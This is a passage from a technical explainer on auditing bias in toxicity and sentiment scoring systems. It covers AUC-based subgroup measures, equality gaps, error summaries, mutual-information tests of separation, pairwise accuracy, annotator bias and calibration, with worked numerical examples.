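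For counterfactual pairs, individual scores can change between versions even when the Wasserstein-1 distance is small. If changing the name on two résumés moves one score from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other from 0.7 to 0.3, the distance is 0, but the mean absolute shift is 0.4. The distance is calculated by matching scores in whichever way makes the average shift smallest, so it can never exceed the mean absolute shift within the actual pairs. It would therefore miss many of the individual changes that Nghiem and colleagues found in their 2026 résumé audit.

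Like other tests of independence, these distances do not measure whether scores are correct. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows that if the true values differ between groups, any system that gives both groups the same distribution of scores must make errors for at least one of them. Suppose reviews by the customers who stayed in worse hotels have an average human rating of 0.4, and the other group's reviews average 0.6. Equal distributions would mean equal average scores, so the scores for at least one group would be off by at least 0.1 on average.

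## What can be measured when the scores are continuous but the labels are yes or no?

Programs that screen online comments usually return a probability that a comment is toxic, while the test data label each comment only as toxic or not. The error rates therefore depend on the threshold above which a comment is flagged. *How AI Fails* (2025), for example, has a threshold slider that shows how the share of harmless posts flagged as toxic changes for posts in African American English and in standard English. Error rates across all thresholds are awkward to report and compare, so researchers have looked for summaries that do not require choosing a threshold.

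### Average scores among texts with the same label

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores such as those US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They defined two conditions, in which E stands for the average:

- Balance for the positive class: E(S | Y = 1, A = a) = E(S | Y = 1, A = b)
- Balance for the negative class: E(S | Y = 0, A = a) = E(S | Y = 0, A = b)

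For comments, balance requires the average score of toxic comments to be the same in both groups, and likewise for harmless comments. A group whose comments are more often toxic can still have a higher average overall. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that balance usually conflicts with calibration within groups.

If every score is 0 or 1, the average score among harmless comments is the share that received a 1, which is the false positive rate. The average score among toxic comments is 1 minus the false negative rate. Balance then means that false positive rates and false negative rates are each equal across groups, which is equalized odds.

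For scores between 0 and 1, the average score of harmless comments equals the false positive rate averaged over all thresholds. If harmless comments average 0.10 in one group and 0.25 in another, the second group's false positive rate, averaged across thresholds, is 15 percentage points higher.

As with the mean score gap, equal averages can hide large differences at particular thresholds. Suppose every harmless comment in group A scores 0.20, while in group B 80% score 0.02 and 20% score 0.92. Both groups average 0.20, but at a threshold of 0.5 the false positive rate is 0% for A and 20% for B. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) therefore reports the Wasserstein-1 distance within each true class as well as the difference in means. In this example the distance is 0.29.

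### The chance of ranking two texts correctly

Another approach is to check whether the scores put comments in the right order. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

- AUC = P(S₁ > S₀), where S₁ is the score of a random positive text and S₀ that of a random negative one

An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, while random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. AUC stands for area under the curve, and the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged because the order stays the same. The share of toxic comments doesn't affect it either, because the AUC is based on pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment.

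Comparing the AUC of each group can miss serious unfairness. If a system adds 0.3 to every score in one group, the order within that group does not change, so neither does its AUC. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) trained a model on records of US defendants to predict who would not reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which suggests that the model was slightly better for Black defendants. But when Kallus and Zhou compared defendants across groups, a Black defendant who did not reoffend was ranked as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent offence in only 60% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%.

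A shrinking gap between the groups' AUCs can also mislead. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that a correction could reduce the gap while producing more false negatives, which in medicine are missed cases of disease.

### The five measures of Borkan and colleagues

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed a set of measures that compare texts both within and across groups. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. They call the comments that mention a given group the subgroup and all other comments the background. Each measure is based on the probability that one kind of comment outscores another:

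- Subgroup AUC = P(toxic subgroup comment outscores harmless subgroup comment)
- Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC = P(toxic background comment outscores harmless subgroup comment)
- Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC = P(toxic subgroup comment outscores harmless background comment)
- Negative average equality gap = 1/2 − P(harmless background comment outscores harmless subgroup comment)
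- Positive average equality gap = 1/2 − P(toxic background comment outscores toxic subgroup comment)

A low subgroup AUC means the system has trouble telling toxic from harmless comments about the group. A low BPSN AUC means harmless comments about the group score as high as toxic comments about other things, so thresholds that suit those other comments will produce false positives for the group. A low BNSP AUC points to false negatives in the same way.

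The two equality gaps compare comments with the same label, so the ideal value is 0. They range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means the subgroup tends to score higher. The paper also defines the gap for positive-label comments as an area between curves, but that formula gives the opposite sign. An auditor should therefore check which version a program uses.

Suppose the background has three harmless comments, scored 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and three toxic ones, scored 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The table shows three ways a system might score six comments about a subgroup:

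| | Harmless | Toxic | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative gap | Positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score 0.15 higher | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Every score 0.25 higher | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Poorly separated | 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

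In the second row, the subgroup AUC is perfect although every score is 0.25 too high. The BPSN AUC is 8/9 because a harmless subgroup comment at 0.55 scores higher than a toxic background comment at 0.50, the only one of the nine pairs in the wrong order. In the third row, the wrongly ordered pair lies within the subgroup, so of the three AUCs only the subgroup AUC falls. A large downward shift would lower the BNSP AUC.

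In the first row, all three AUCs are perfect and only the equality gaps show the shift, which can still cause harm. A threshold of 0.40 separates the background comments without error but flags one of the subgroup's three harmless comments. A threshold of 0.47 would avoid this. The AUCs therefore show whether a threshold that works for everyone exists, but they don't show whether the company has chosen it.

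### Does a gap of zero mean equal averages?

Borkan and colleagues state that an average equality gap of 0 means that the two distributions "have identical means". This is true of two normal distributions but not in general. Suppose half of the subgroup's toxic comments score 0.4 and half score 1.0, while every toxic background comment scores 0.5. The background comment has the higher score in half the pairs, so the gap is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. But the means are 0.7 and 0.5, so the system violates balance for the positive class by 0.2.

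The two means can also be equal when the gap is not zero. If the subgroup's scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, both means are 0.5, but the background score is higher in two-thirds of the pairs, so the gap is −0.17.

A gap of zero doesn't guarantee similar error rates either. In the first example, at a threshold of 0.45, the system misses half the toxic comments in the subgroup and none in the background. At 0.6, it still misses half in the subgroup but misses all of them in the background. Borkan and colleagues prove that a zero gap implies equal true positive rates at some threshold between 0 and 1, but in this example the rates are equal only below 0.4, where the system flags every toxic comment.

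Czarnowska and colleagues applied the equality gaps to their sentiment classifiers and note another limit. The gaps measure how likely one group is to score lower, but not how much lower, so a difference of 0.01 can be enough to produce the maximum value, as with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The researchers therefore place these measures between a fairness measure and a significance test. That comparison goes a little too far, since a p-value shrinks as the auditor collects more texts and an equality gap does not. The sign of the gap was useful in their experiments because it showed that the classifier rated sentences mentioning cisgender people as less positive than others.

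Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics can also miss a difference in how spread out the scores are. In their simulation, the subgroup's scores were more spread out than the background's but had the same means and did not overlap with the opposite class. All three AUCs were 1.0, and both gaps were within 0.02 of zero.

### Two versions of a toxicity model

They then compared an early version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later one, for which its developers had added training data to correct the model's associations between certain identity words and toxicity. The first test used 77,000 simple sentences generated from templates with 50 identity terms, half of them toxic. These are some of the results:

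| Term | BPSN AUC, early version | BPSN AUC, later version | Negative gap, early version | Negative gap, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The early version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence without the word in 57% of pairs. The subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so an auditor who compared only sentences containing the word would have seen almost nothing wrong.

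The later version ranked these sentences much better, but the negative gap barely changed. A gap of 0.45 means that a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than a harmless sentence without it in 95% of pairs. The correction had mostly moved harmless sentences with the word below the toxic ones, but they still tended to score higher than other harmless sentences. For "black", the negative gap grew.

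The second test used 1.8 million real comments. Human raters had labelled 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. About 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people. Such differences in the share of toxic comments had distorted an earlier measure, pinned AUC, which mixes a group's comments with a sample of all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), by the same researchers, explains that these differences can make pinned AUC overstate or understate bias. The newer measures do not have this problem.

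The results were worse and varied more between groups on real comments than on the generated sentences. The later version did better on comments of under 100 characters, where the developers had added most of the new training data, but results across comments of all lengths changed much less.

The measures also work for words that do not name a group. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, applied them to 120 words that were unusually common in tweets scored as toxic in seven countries. The average BPSN AUC was 0.88 and the average BNSP AUC was 0.98, so the model was more prone to false positives than to false negatives. A low AUC is evidence of unfairness only if the word should not affect the score, and the lowest BPSN AUC, 0.71, was for a cluster consisting mostly of insults, which ought to raise a toxicity score.

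### Good rankings and bad decisions

Researchers still use these measures, for example in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), a study of hate speech detection. Recent audits also show that scores can rank texts well and still lead to poor decisions. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services. On a set of mostly machine-written texts with implicit hate speech, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. The scores ranked the texts fairly well, but the threshold was far too high for this material. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. They used pinned AUC for individual groups, after balancing hateful and harmless texts within each group to avoid that measure's main weakness.

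Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found that improving a ranking can make some errors worse. Surana trained a toxicity model in the usual way and then again with extra weight on comments from rare groups. For comments mentioning white people, the results were:

| | Usual training | Extra weight on rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 |
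| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 |
| Average score of harmless comments | 0.214 | 0.129 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| Error rate at 0.5, compared with the background | 19.9 points higher | 21.7 points higher |

A platform that automatically removed comments scoring above 0.9 would have deleted about twenty times as many harmless comments as before, even though the BPSN AUC and the average score both suggest fewer false positives. The scores of most harmless comments moved closer to 0, which improved the ranking and the average, but a few moved close to 1. The test set had only 276 comments mentioning white people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared for comments mentioning Muslims and gay or lesbian people.

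Borkan and colleagues proposed several measures because a single one can hide important differences, but some researchers combine them into one number. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) averages the three AUCs into a "Bias AUC", which was 0.74 for two language models and 0.49 for a third, Gemma-7B. The paper's combined scores imply that Gemma's overall AUC was also about 0.50, meaning that the model could not tell toxic comments from harmless ones at all, whichever group they mentioned. Its low Bias AUC is therefore not evidence of severe bias.

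### When the label is itself a rating

None of these measures applies directly when the reference score is a rating, because a rating doesn't define a class of positive texts to average over or draw from at random.

Even the toxicity labels often come from ratings. The comments that Borkan and colleagues released have toxicity ratings from 0 to 1, and both Ghosh and colleagues and Surana turn these into yes-or-no labels with a cutoff of 0.5. Misordering two comments rated 0.49 and 0.51 therefore lowers the AUC as much as misordering two rated 0.0 and 1.0, and misordering two rated 0.51 and 1.0 does not lower it.

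As with error rates, cutting the ratings into yes-or-no labels can suggest bias where there is none. Suppose a system reproduces every rating exactly. The subgroup's toxic comments have ratings of 0.80 and 0.90, and the background's have ratings of 0.60 and 0.70. The positive average equality gap is 0.5, the worst possible value, and the averages of 0.85 and 0.65 violate balance for the positive class by 0.20. Both gaps arise because the subgroup's toxic comments were more toxic and the yes-or-no labels do not record that difference.

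## How are errors compared across groups when the true scores are continuous?

When the score S and the human rating Y are both continuous, every text has an error, S − Y. An auditor can summarise these errors for each group without dividing anything into classes. Four summaries are common:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) = average of |S − Y|
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) = √(average of (S − Y)²), which gives extra weight to large errors
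- Correlation between S and Y
- Mean signed error = average of S − Y, which is positive if the system scores the group's texts too high on average

The first three can miss a bias that the fourth reveals. Here are invented anger scores for five messages from each group, with the same human ratings in both:

| Human rating | Score, group A | Error | Score, group B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
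| 0.35 | 0.39 | +0.04 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | +0.10 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | +0.14 | 0.66 | −0.14 |

| Summary | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| RMSE | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean signed error | +0.08 | −0.08 |

By the first three measures, the system performs equally well for both groups. But in a queue sorted by anger, a message from group A rated 0.65 goes ahead of a message from group B rated 0.80, because the system scores them 0.75 and 0.66. The mean signed error shows the direction of errors but can hide their size, since errors of +0.30 and −0.30 cancel out, so an auditor needs it alongside the MAE.

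Another problem with correlation is that it depends on how much a group's ratings vary. Suppose a system's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20 in one group and 0.10 in the other, the correlations will be about 0.89 and 0.71, although the errors are the same size.

The same task arises in automated exam marking, where a human mark serves as the truth for a machine's score. *Machines Imitating Humans*, from the US education research organisation WestEd, recommends checking correlations and standardised mean differences separately for each group of students. The standardised mean difference is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by a standard deviation, and WestEd gives 0.10 as an example of a limit. The ratings in the table have a standard deviation of 0.21, so both groups would far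 exceed that limit, at about 0.38 in opposite directions. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, studied scores on an English test for speakers of different native languages. They warn that total fairness may be unattainable and that different definitions of fairness may call for different solutions.

### Over-scoring by more than a tolerance

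The nearest analogue of a false positive is a text that the system scores too high by more than some tolerance d. An auditor can calculate two rates for each group:

- Over-scoring rate = P(S − Y > d)
- Under-scoring rate = P(S − Y < −d)

If S and Y can only be 0 or 1 and 0 ≤ d < 1, the texts over-scored by more than d are exactly the false positives. The over-scoring rate is their share of all texts in the group, not just the truly negative ones, so it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of truly negative texts.

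With continuous scores, the result depends on d. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in group A, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in group B.

| Tolerance d | Over-scoring rate, group A | Over-scoring rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 16% |

Group A gets small upward errors on nearly every text, and group B gets large ones on some. A low tolerance reveals the first problem and a high tolerance reveals the second, so the auditor can show both by plotting the over-scoring and under-scoring rates against the tolerance d. The area under the over-scoring curve is the average amount of over-scoring, counting all other texts as zero. Adding the area under the under-scoring curve gives the MAE, and subtracting it instead gives the mean signed error.

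If a single tolerance is necessary, disagreement between human raters is a sensible basis for it, because an error smaller than the usual difference between two panels of annotators can hardly be counted as an error.

Both rates also depend on where a group's ratings lie. On a scale from 0 to 1, no system can over-score a text rated 0.95 by more than 0.05. A group that writes mostly very angry messages will therefore have a low over-scoring rate at most tolerances, regardless of how the system scores those messages.

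### Comparing texts with the same rating

Mean signed error is distorted in a similar way. Systems trained to minimise squared error tend to pull their scores towards the middle of the scale, so they over-score texts with low ratings and under-score texts with high ones. The two groups of hotel guests wrote reviews with average ratings of 0.4 and 0.6. If every review receives the score S = 0.5 + 0.6 × (Y − 0.5), the average scores are 0.44 and 0.56, so the mean signed errors are +0.04 and −0.04. The errors differ even though separation holds exactly, because the score depends only on the rating.

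To avoid this, the auditor can compare average scores among texts with the same rating, where E stands for the average:

- Gap at rating y = E(S | Y = y, A = a) − E(S | Y = y, A = b)

For the hotel reviews, this gap is zero at every rating. To measure the gap, the auditor fits a curve of scores against ratings for each group and takes the vertical distance between the curves. The result is in the units of the score, has a sign, and shows whether the bias affects mild texts or strong ones.

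Even if the average scores match at every rating, one group's scores may still vary more, which violates separation.

### Guessing the group from the score

Steinberg and colleagues measure separation by how much a system's score helps someone guess the group of a text's author when they already know the text's true rating. If separation holds, the score adds no information about the group. The measurement has three steps.

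It starts from a ratio of two probability densities, which should equal 1 for every score s and true value y:

- r = P(S = s | Y = y, A = 1) / P(S = s | Y = y, A = 0)

These densities are hard to estimate directly. Bayes' rule, which reverses the direction of a conditional probability, turns the ratio into one about groups:

- r = [P(A = 1 | y, s) / P(A = 0 | y, s)] × [P(A = 0 | y) / P(A = 1 | y)]

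Every term is now the probability that a text belongs to a group, which an ordinary classifier can estimate. The auditor trains one classifier to guess the group from the true value alone and another to guess it from the true value and the score. With ρ for the probabilities they assign, the auditor can average r over all the texts, or use the same two classifiers to estimate the mutual information, a measure of how much the score reveals about the group:

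- Mutual information = average of log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, sᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)]
- Normalised mutual information = mutual information / average of [−log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)]

Here aᵢ is the actual group of text i. The normalised version runs from 0, if the score adds nothing, to 1, if the score and the true value together identify the group with certainty. For example, suppose the true value doesn't help predict the group, so the first classifier gives each group a probability of 0.5. If the second classifier always gives one group a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, the normalised mutual information is about 0.28.

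Steinberg and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems, each with 1,000 cases. They drew true values evenly from −10 to 10 and added random errors to produce the scores. The last column shows how well the second classifier guessed the group, where 50% is no better than chance:

| Simulated system | Average ratio | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy of group guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
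| Both groups treated alike | 1.02 | −0.01 | 50% |
| Scores shifted for one group | 9.71 | 0.89 | 99% |
| True values shifted for one group, but not the scores | 6.36 | 0.84 | 99% |
| Scores more spread out in one group | 1.73 | 0.32 | 76% |

The small negative value comes from estimation error. In the third system, both groups had the same distribution of scores, so a test of independence would not have detected a problem. In the fourth, only the spread of the errors differed between groups, so the gap in average scores at each true value would have been about zero, but the mutual information was clearly above zero.

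The bias in the second and third systems was extreme, since a classifier could identify the group almost perfectly. Sentiment systems usually have much smaller biases. Suppose the groups are equal in size and have similar ratings, and a system scores one group 0.03 too high, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. The normalised mutual information would be only about 0.016. If the standard deviation were 0.20, it would be about 0.004, so a less accurate system with the same bias would look fairer. A system that gave every text the same score would get 0, the best possible value.

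Steinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict crime rates in US communities, with a penalty for differences between the average predictions for Black and non-Black communities with the same true rate. A stronger penalty brought both measures closer to their ideal values, but it did so by pulling all the predictions towards the average, and the prediction error rose. An auditor should therefore report a measure of accuracy alongside any measure of separation.

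The average ratio also reached its ideal value at a weaker penalty than the mutual information did. Steinberg and colleagues explain that a model can be clearly and equally unfair to both groups and still have an average ratio near 1. They found the mutual information more stable and easier to interpret. Xu gives another reason to prefer the mutual information, proving that it is zero exactly when separation holds and that it limits what any other test can find. If I is the mutual information before normalising, a quantity calculated from the score and one calculated from the group have an average covariance of at most √(2I), provided both quantities lie between −1 and 1 and average zero at each true value. An I of 0.02 therefore allows a covariance of 0.2, so a value that looks negligible may not be.

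### Rankings that change with the estimator

When a classifier fails to guess the group, the system may be fair or the classifier may be poor, and Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, investigated how much the choice of method matters. They ranked 22 models on the same three datasets as in their 2025 study by how far the models departed from separation, once with the average ratio and once with another published measure of the same criterion.

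The two rankings correlated at 0.86 for law students' grades, 0.64 for crime levels and −0.17 for insurance costs, so on the insurance data one method's ranking was no help in predicting the other's. Measures of independence can agree much better. Two methods that compare the groups' distributions of predictions directly gave rankings that correlated at 0.90 or more on all three datasets. Rank correlations can exaggerate disagreement, because if 22 models are almost equally fair, tiny estimation errors will reorder them. But the same errors can affect the result when an auditor has to choose between two similar systems.

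In their 2025 study, Almajed and colleagues looked for the reason that variants of Steinberg and colleagues' method produced different rankings. One possible cause was that the ratio grows sharply when a classifier is nearly certain. If the probability for one group rises from 0.9990 to 0.9999, the ratio of the two probabilities rises from 999 to 9,999, so a few texts can dominate the average. In one test of independence on the crime data, the average ratio was 79.78, which indicates extreme unfairness. Capping the probabilities at 0.999 reduced it to 46.17, a cap of 0.99 reduced it to 8.19, and a cap of 0.9 reduced it to 0.94, which indicates near-perfect fairness.

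They also created 40 artificial datasets in which two groups' values moved steadily further apart. When the groups overlapped heavily, five classifiers' estimates of independence ranked the datasets almost correctly, averaging a 0.94 correlation with the true ranking. When the groups were three to four standard deviations apart, the average fell to 0.66, and one classifier's ranking had a slight negative correlation with the true one. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 made the classifiers agree again on the artificial data, but on real data it sometimes improved agreement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it. Extreme probabilities therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

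This is somewhat reassuring for sentiment audits, where groups' scores usually overlap heavily. The mutual information also changes less sharply than the ratio because it uses logarithms. In the example above, the change from 0.9990 to 0.9999 would add less than 0.001 to the logarithm for a text from the favoured group, though it would subtract 2.3 for a text from the other group. Neither study by Almajed and colleagues tested the mutual information. Their advice to use several measures is still sound, and audits using this method should also try several classifiers.

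### Putting pairs of texts in order

One response to these difficulties is to avoid densities altogether and ask whether the system puts texts in the right order. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, define pairwise accuracy for any two groups i and j:

- Pairwise accuracy for i over j = P(S > S′ | Y > Y′), where the first text comes from group i and the second from group j

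This extends the AUC comparisons used for toxic and harmless comments to cases where the true score is a rating. With two groups there are four accuracies, two within groups and two across them. In the table of ten angry messages, the order is always correct within each group. It is also correct in all ten cross-group pairs where the angrier message comes from group A, but in only eight of the ten where it comes from group B. This 20-percentage-point gap shows a bias that does not appear in the MAE, the RMSE or the correlation, and it reflects how customers are ordered in a queue.

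Narasimhan and colleagues trained models to keep such gaps small. For law students' grades, the gap between women and men fell from 0.30 to 0.02, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. For crime rates, they used the percentage of Black residents in each community instead of dividing communities into two groups. The gap was between pairs in which the community with more crime had the higher percentage and pairs in which it had the lower percentage. This gap fell from 0.33 to 0.03, but the mean squared error rose by a third, from 0.021 to 0.028.

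Narasimhan and colleagues also note that cross-group comparisons are often less reliable, because raters may know only one kind of material well. For example, jazz lovers rate jazz with four or five stars, while critics rate classical music with anything from one to five. A system could then learn that jazz is better, even though its raters are merely more generous. They suggest that in such cases it may be better to compare only the within-group accuracies. In a sentiment audit, this would miss the bias in the scores for the ten messages, because both within-group accuracies are 100%.

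### Weighting the training data

Xi and Yu try to improve separation before training. Their method, FairReweighing, gives each training case with group a and true value y the weight P(a)P(y) / P(a, y). Suppose 20% of the training texts come from group B and 10% of all texts have ratings near 0.8. If group and rating were unrelated, 2% of the texts would be from group B with ratings near 0.8. If only 1% are, each of these texts gets a weight of 2. The method estimates these shares from nearby ratings.

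Xi and Yu measured the results with the mutual information, without normalising it. The figures below are for the version of their method that counts neighbours within a fixed distance:

| Dataset | Mutual information, untreated | Mutual information, FairReweighing | Mean squared error, untreated | Mean squared error, FairReweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
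| Crime rates | 0.191 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

The method of Narasimhan and colleagues reached 0.036 and 0.065 on the same data. Xi and Yu acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair, because none of the rival methods was designed to achieve separation.

FairReweighing also comes with a proof that a model trained this way satisfies separation on its training data. The proof assumes that, among cases with the same true value, the inputs do not depend on the group. In sentiment analysis the input is the text, so equally angry speakers of two dialects would have to use the same words. They do not, so the proof does not apply to the kind of bias that Dorn and colleagues found in tweets, although the method might still reduce it.

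### Asking people for comparisons

In *Comparative Separation*, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) go further than Narasimhan and colleagues by not using ratings at all. Annotators only say which of two items ranks higher, which people find easier and do more consistently than giving numerical ratings. Their criterion, comparative separation, holds if all four pairwise accuracies are equal. Xi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary separation for binary classifiers. In that case, an audit needs about twice as many pairs as it would single labels, because half the pairs are ties.

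Xi and colleagues have not proved that the two criteria are equivalent for continuous values, and their one experiment with such values raised doubts. They trained a model to estimate the effort needed for 284 software development tasks. FairReweighing nearly halved the mutual information, from 0.011 to 0.006, but the share of tests that detected a violation of comparative separation fell only from 33.4% to 31.3%. They suggest that the model may have had little bias to begin with, or that the criteria may not be equivalent.

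Separation and comparative separation are not equivalent. Suppose all texts have ratings of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and a system scores group A correctly and group B 0.1 too high. Every pair with different ratings is still in the right order, so comparative separation holds, but separation does not. Now suppose a system makes random errors of the same size in both groups, so separation holds. If group A's ratings range across the whole scale and group B's all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the system will often put two texts from group B in the wrong order but rarely do so for group A, so comparative separation fails. Binary labels avoid both problems because every positive case is the same distance from every negative one.

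Pairwise comparisons are still attractive for sentiment because some already exist. In the 2018 competition, which used best–worst scaling, annotators picked the most and least positive of four tweets, which gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. An auditor could use these judgements directly.

### When the ratings themselves are wrong

All of these methods treat the human judgements as the truth. Xi and Yu explicitly assume that the labels are "accurate and fair" and leave experts in each field to check this. If annotators are biased, the audit can get the result backwards. Suppose they rate one group's messages 0.10 angrier than speakers of that group's dialect would. A system that has learned this bias has a mean signed error of zero and passes, while one that scores the messages as the speakers would has an error of −0.10 and appears in the audit to under-score the group.

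Xi and Yu trained models to predict ratings of how attractive people's faces are, once with the average ratings of 60 people and once with the ratings of a single person. Even with the single rater and without any treatment, the mutual information was only 0.046 for sex and 0.003 for race. The model therefore reproduced that person's ratings about equally well for each group, but this does not show that the person judged the groups fairly.

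There is good reason to doubt human ratings of emotion and sentiment. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on speech systems, reports that annotators are more accurate with speakers from their own cultural background and less accurate with accents they do not share. It warns that models trained on such labels learn the annotators' prejudices and spread them. *MOS-Bias* (2026) notes that researchers have found that annotators' gender, age and cultural background systematically affect sentiment labels. It adds that averaging the labels tends to hide the differences between groups of annotators. An average also gives more weight to annotators who rated more items. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a sentiment dataset of Icelandic blog comments, about 65% of the 170 annotators had a university degree. The average annotator made 114 annotations, but half made fewer than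 28.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be biased. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found cases where annotators disagreed a great deal but their errors balanced out, and infrequent cases where they agreed strongly but had a large bias. The high reliability of the 2018 valence scores therefore doesn't show that they were fair. If every annotator reads too much anger into a dialect, both random halves of the annotations contain the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it.

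Noisy ratings can make an accurate system look biased, even if the ratings themselves are unbiased. Suppose 15% of the variation in each group's ratings is noise, and the average true sentiment is 0.4 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Among texts rated 0.5, those from the first group are more likely to be rated too high by chance, and those from the second too low. Their true sentiment averages 0.485 in the first group and 0.515 in the second. A system that measured true sentiment perfectly would therefore show a gap of 0.03 between groups at the same rating, as large as many of the gaps that auditors report as bias. More annotators per text would shrink this gap, but they would not remove a bias that the annotators share.

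To detect a shared bias, the auditor needs a second set of ratings from people who know the group's language. Annotators from inside and outside the group can rate the same sample of texts. If the insiders are the better judges, the average difference between the two sets of ratings estimates how far off the outsiders are. With only three insiders, as in Dorn and colleagues' study, one person's rating habits can shift the reference scores for the group.

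## Can a score be calibrated for every group and still treat equal texts equally?

Separation compares the scores of texts that have the same human rating. But an employee who sees an anger score of 0.71 on a customer's message has no rating to look at, and wants to know how angry messages with that score usually are. If the score is calibrated within groups, the answer is 0.71 whichever group the customer belongs to. The condition has two forms:

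- For a class probability: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s
- For a rated intensity: E(Y | S = s, A = a) = s

In the first form of calibration, when a system gives messages a 70% probability of being angry, 70% of them are angry in each group. In the second, messages that score 0.70 have an average rating of 0.70 in each group. A system can meet one condition and fail the other. The score of 0.97 for "Good kettle, works fine" may be well calibrated as a probability, because nearly all such reviews are favourable, but it is far too high as a measure of intensity.

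### Why calibration is weaker than sufficiency

For yes-or-no outcomes, calibration within groups guarantees sufficiency, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains, because the average then determines the whole distribution.

The average of a set of ratings does not determine how they are distributed. Suppose that among texts scored 0.50, those from group A all have ratings between 0.45 and 0.55, while half of those from group B are rated 0.10 and half 0.90. The average is 0.50 in both groups, so the score is calibrated there, but sufficiency fails. If the score measured anger, a company that ignored messages with middling scores would overlook furious customers in group B but none in group A.

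In one respect, calibration requires more than sufficiency. A system that scores every text 0.10 too high, but is otherwise accurate, satisfies sufficiency but is not calibrated. Subtracting 0.10 from every score would calibrate it. Terminology varies, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score "well-calibrated" if the same score means the same risk in every group, even if that risk differs from the score.

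A system could be calibrated for more than the average outcome. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must also predict the outcome's variance or skewness correctly for many groups at once. Its formulas imply that halving the calibration error takes about eight times as many training examples for the average alone, and about sixteen times as many for the average and variance together.

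An auditor can test full sufficiency with Steinberg and colleagues' method for separation by swapping the score and the rating. In their simulated system whose scores were more spread out in one group, the normalised mutual information for sufficiency was 0.26. Comparing average ratings would have shown little difference between the groups over most of that system's range.

### Comparing ratings within score bins

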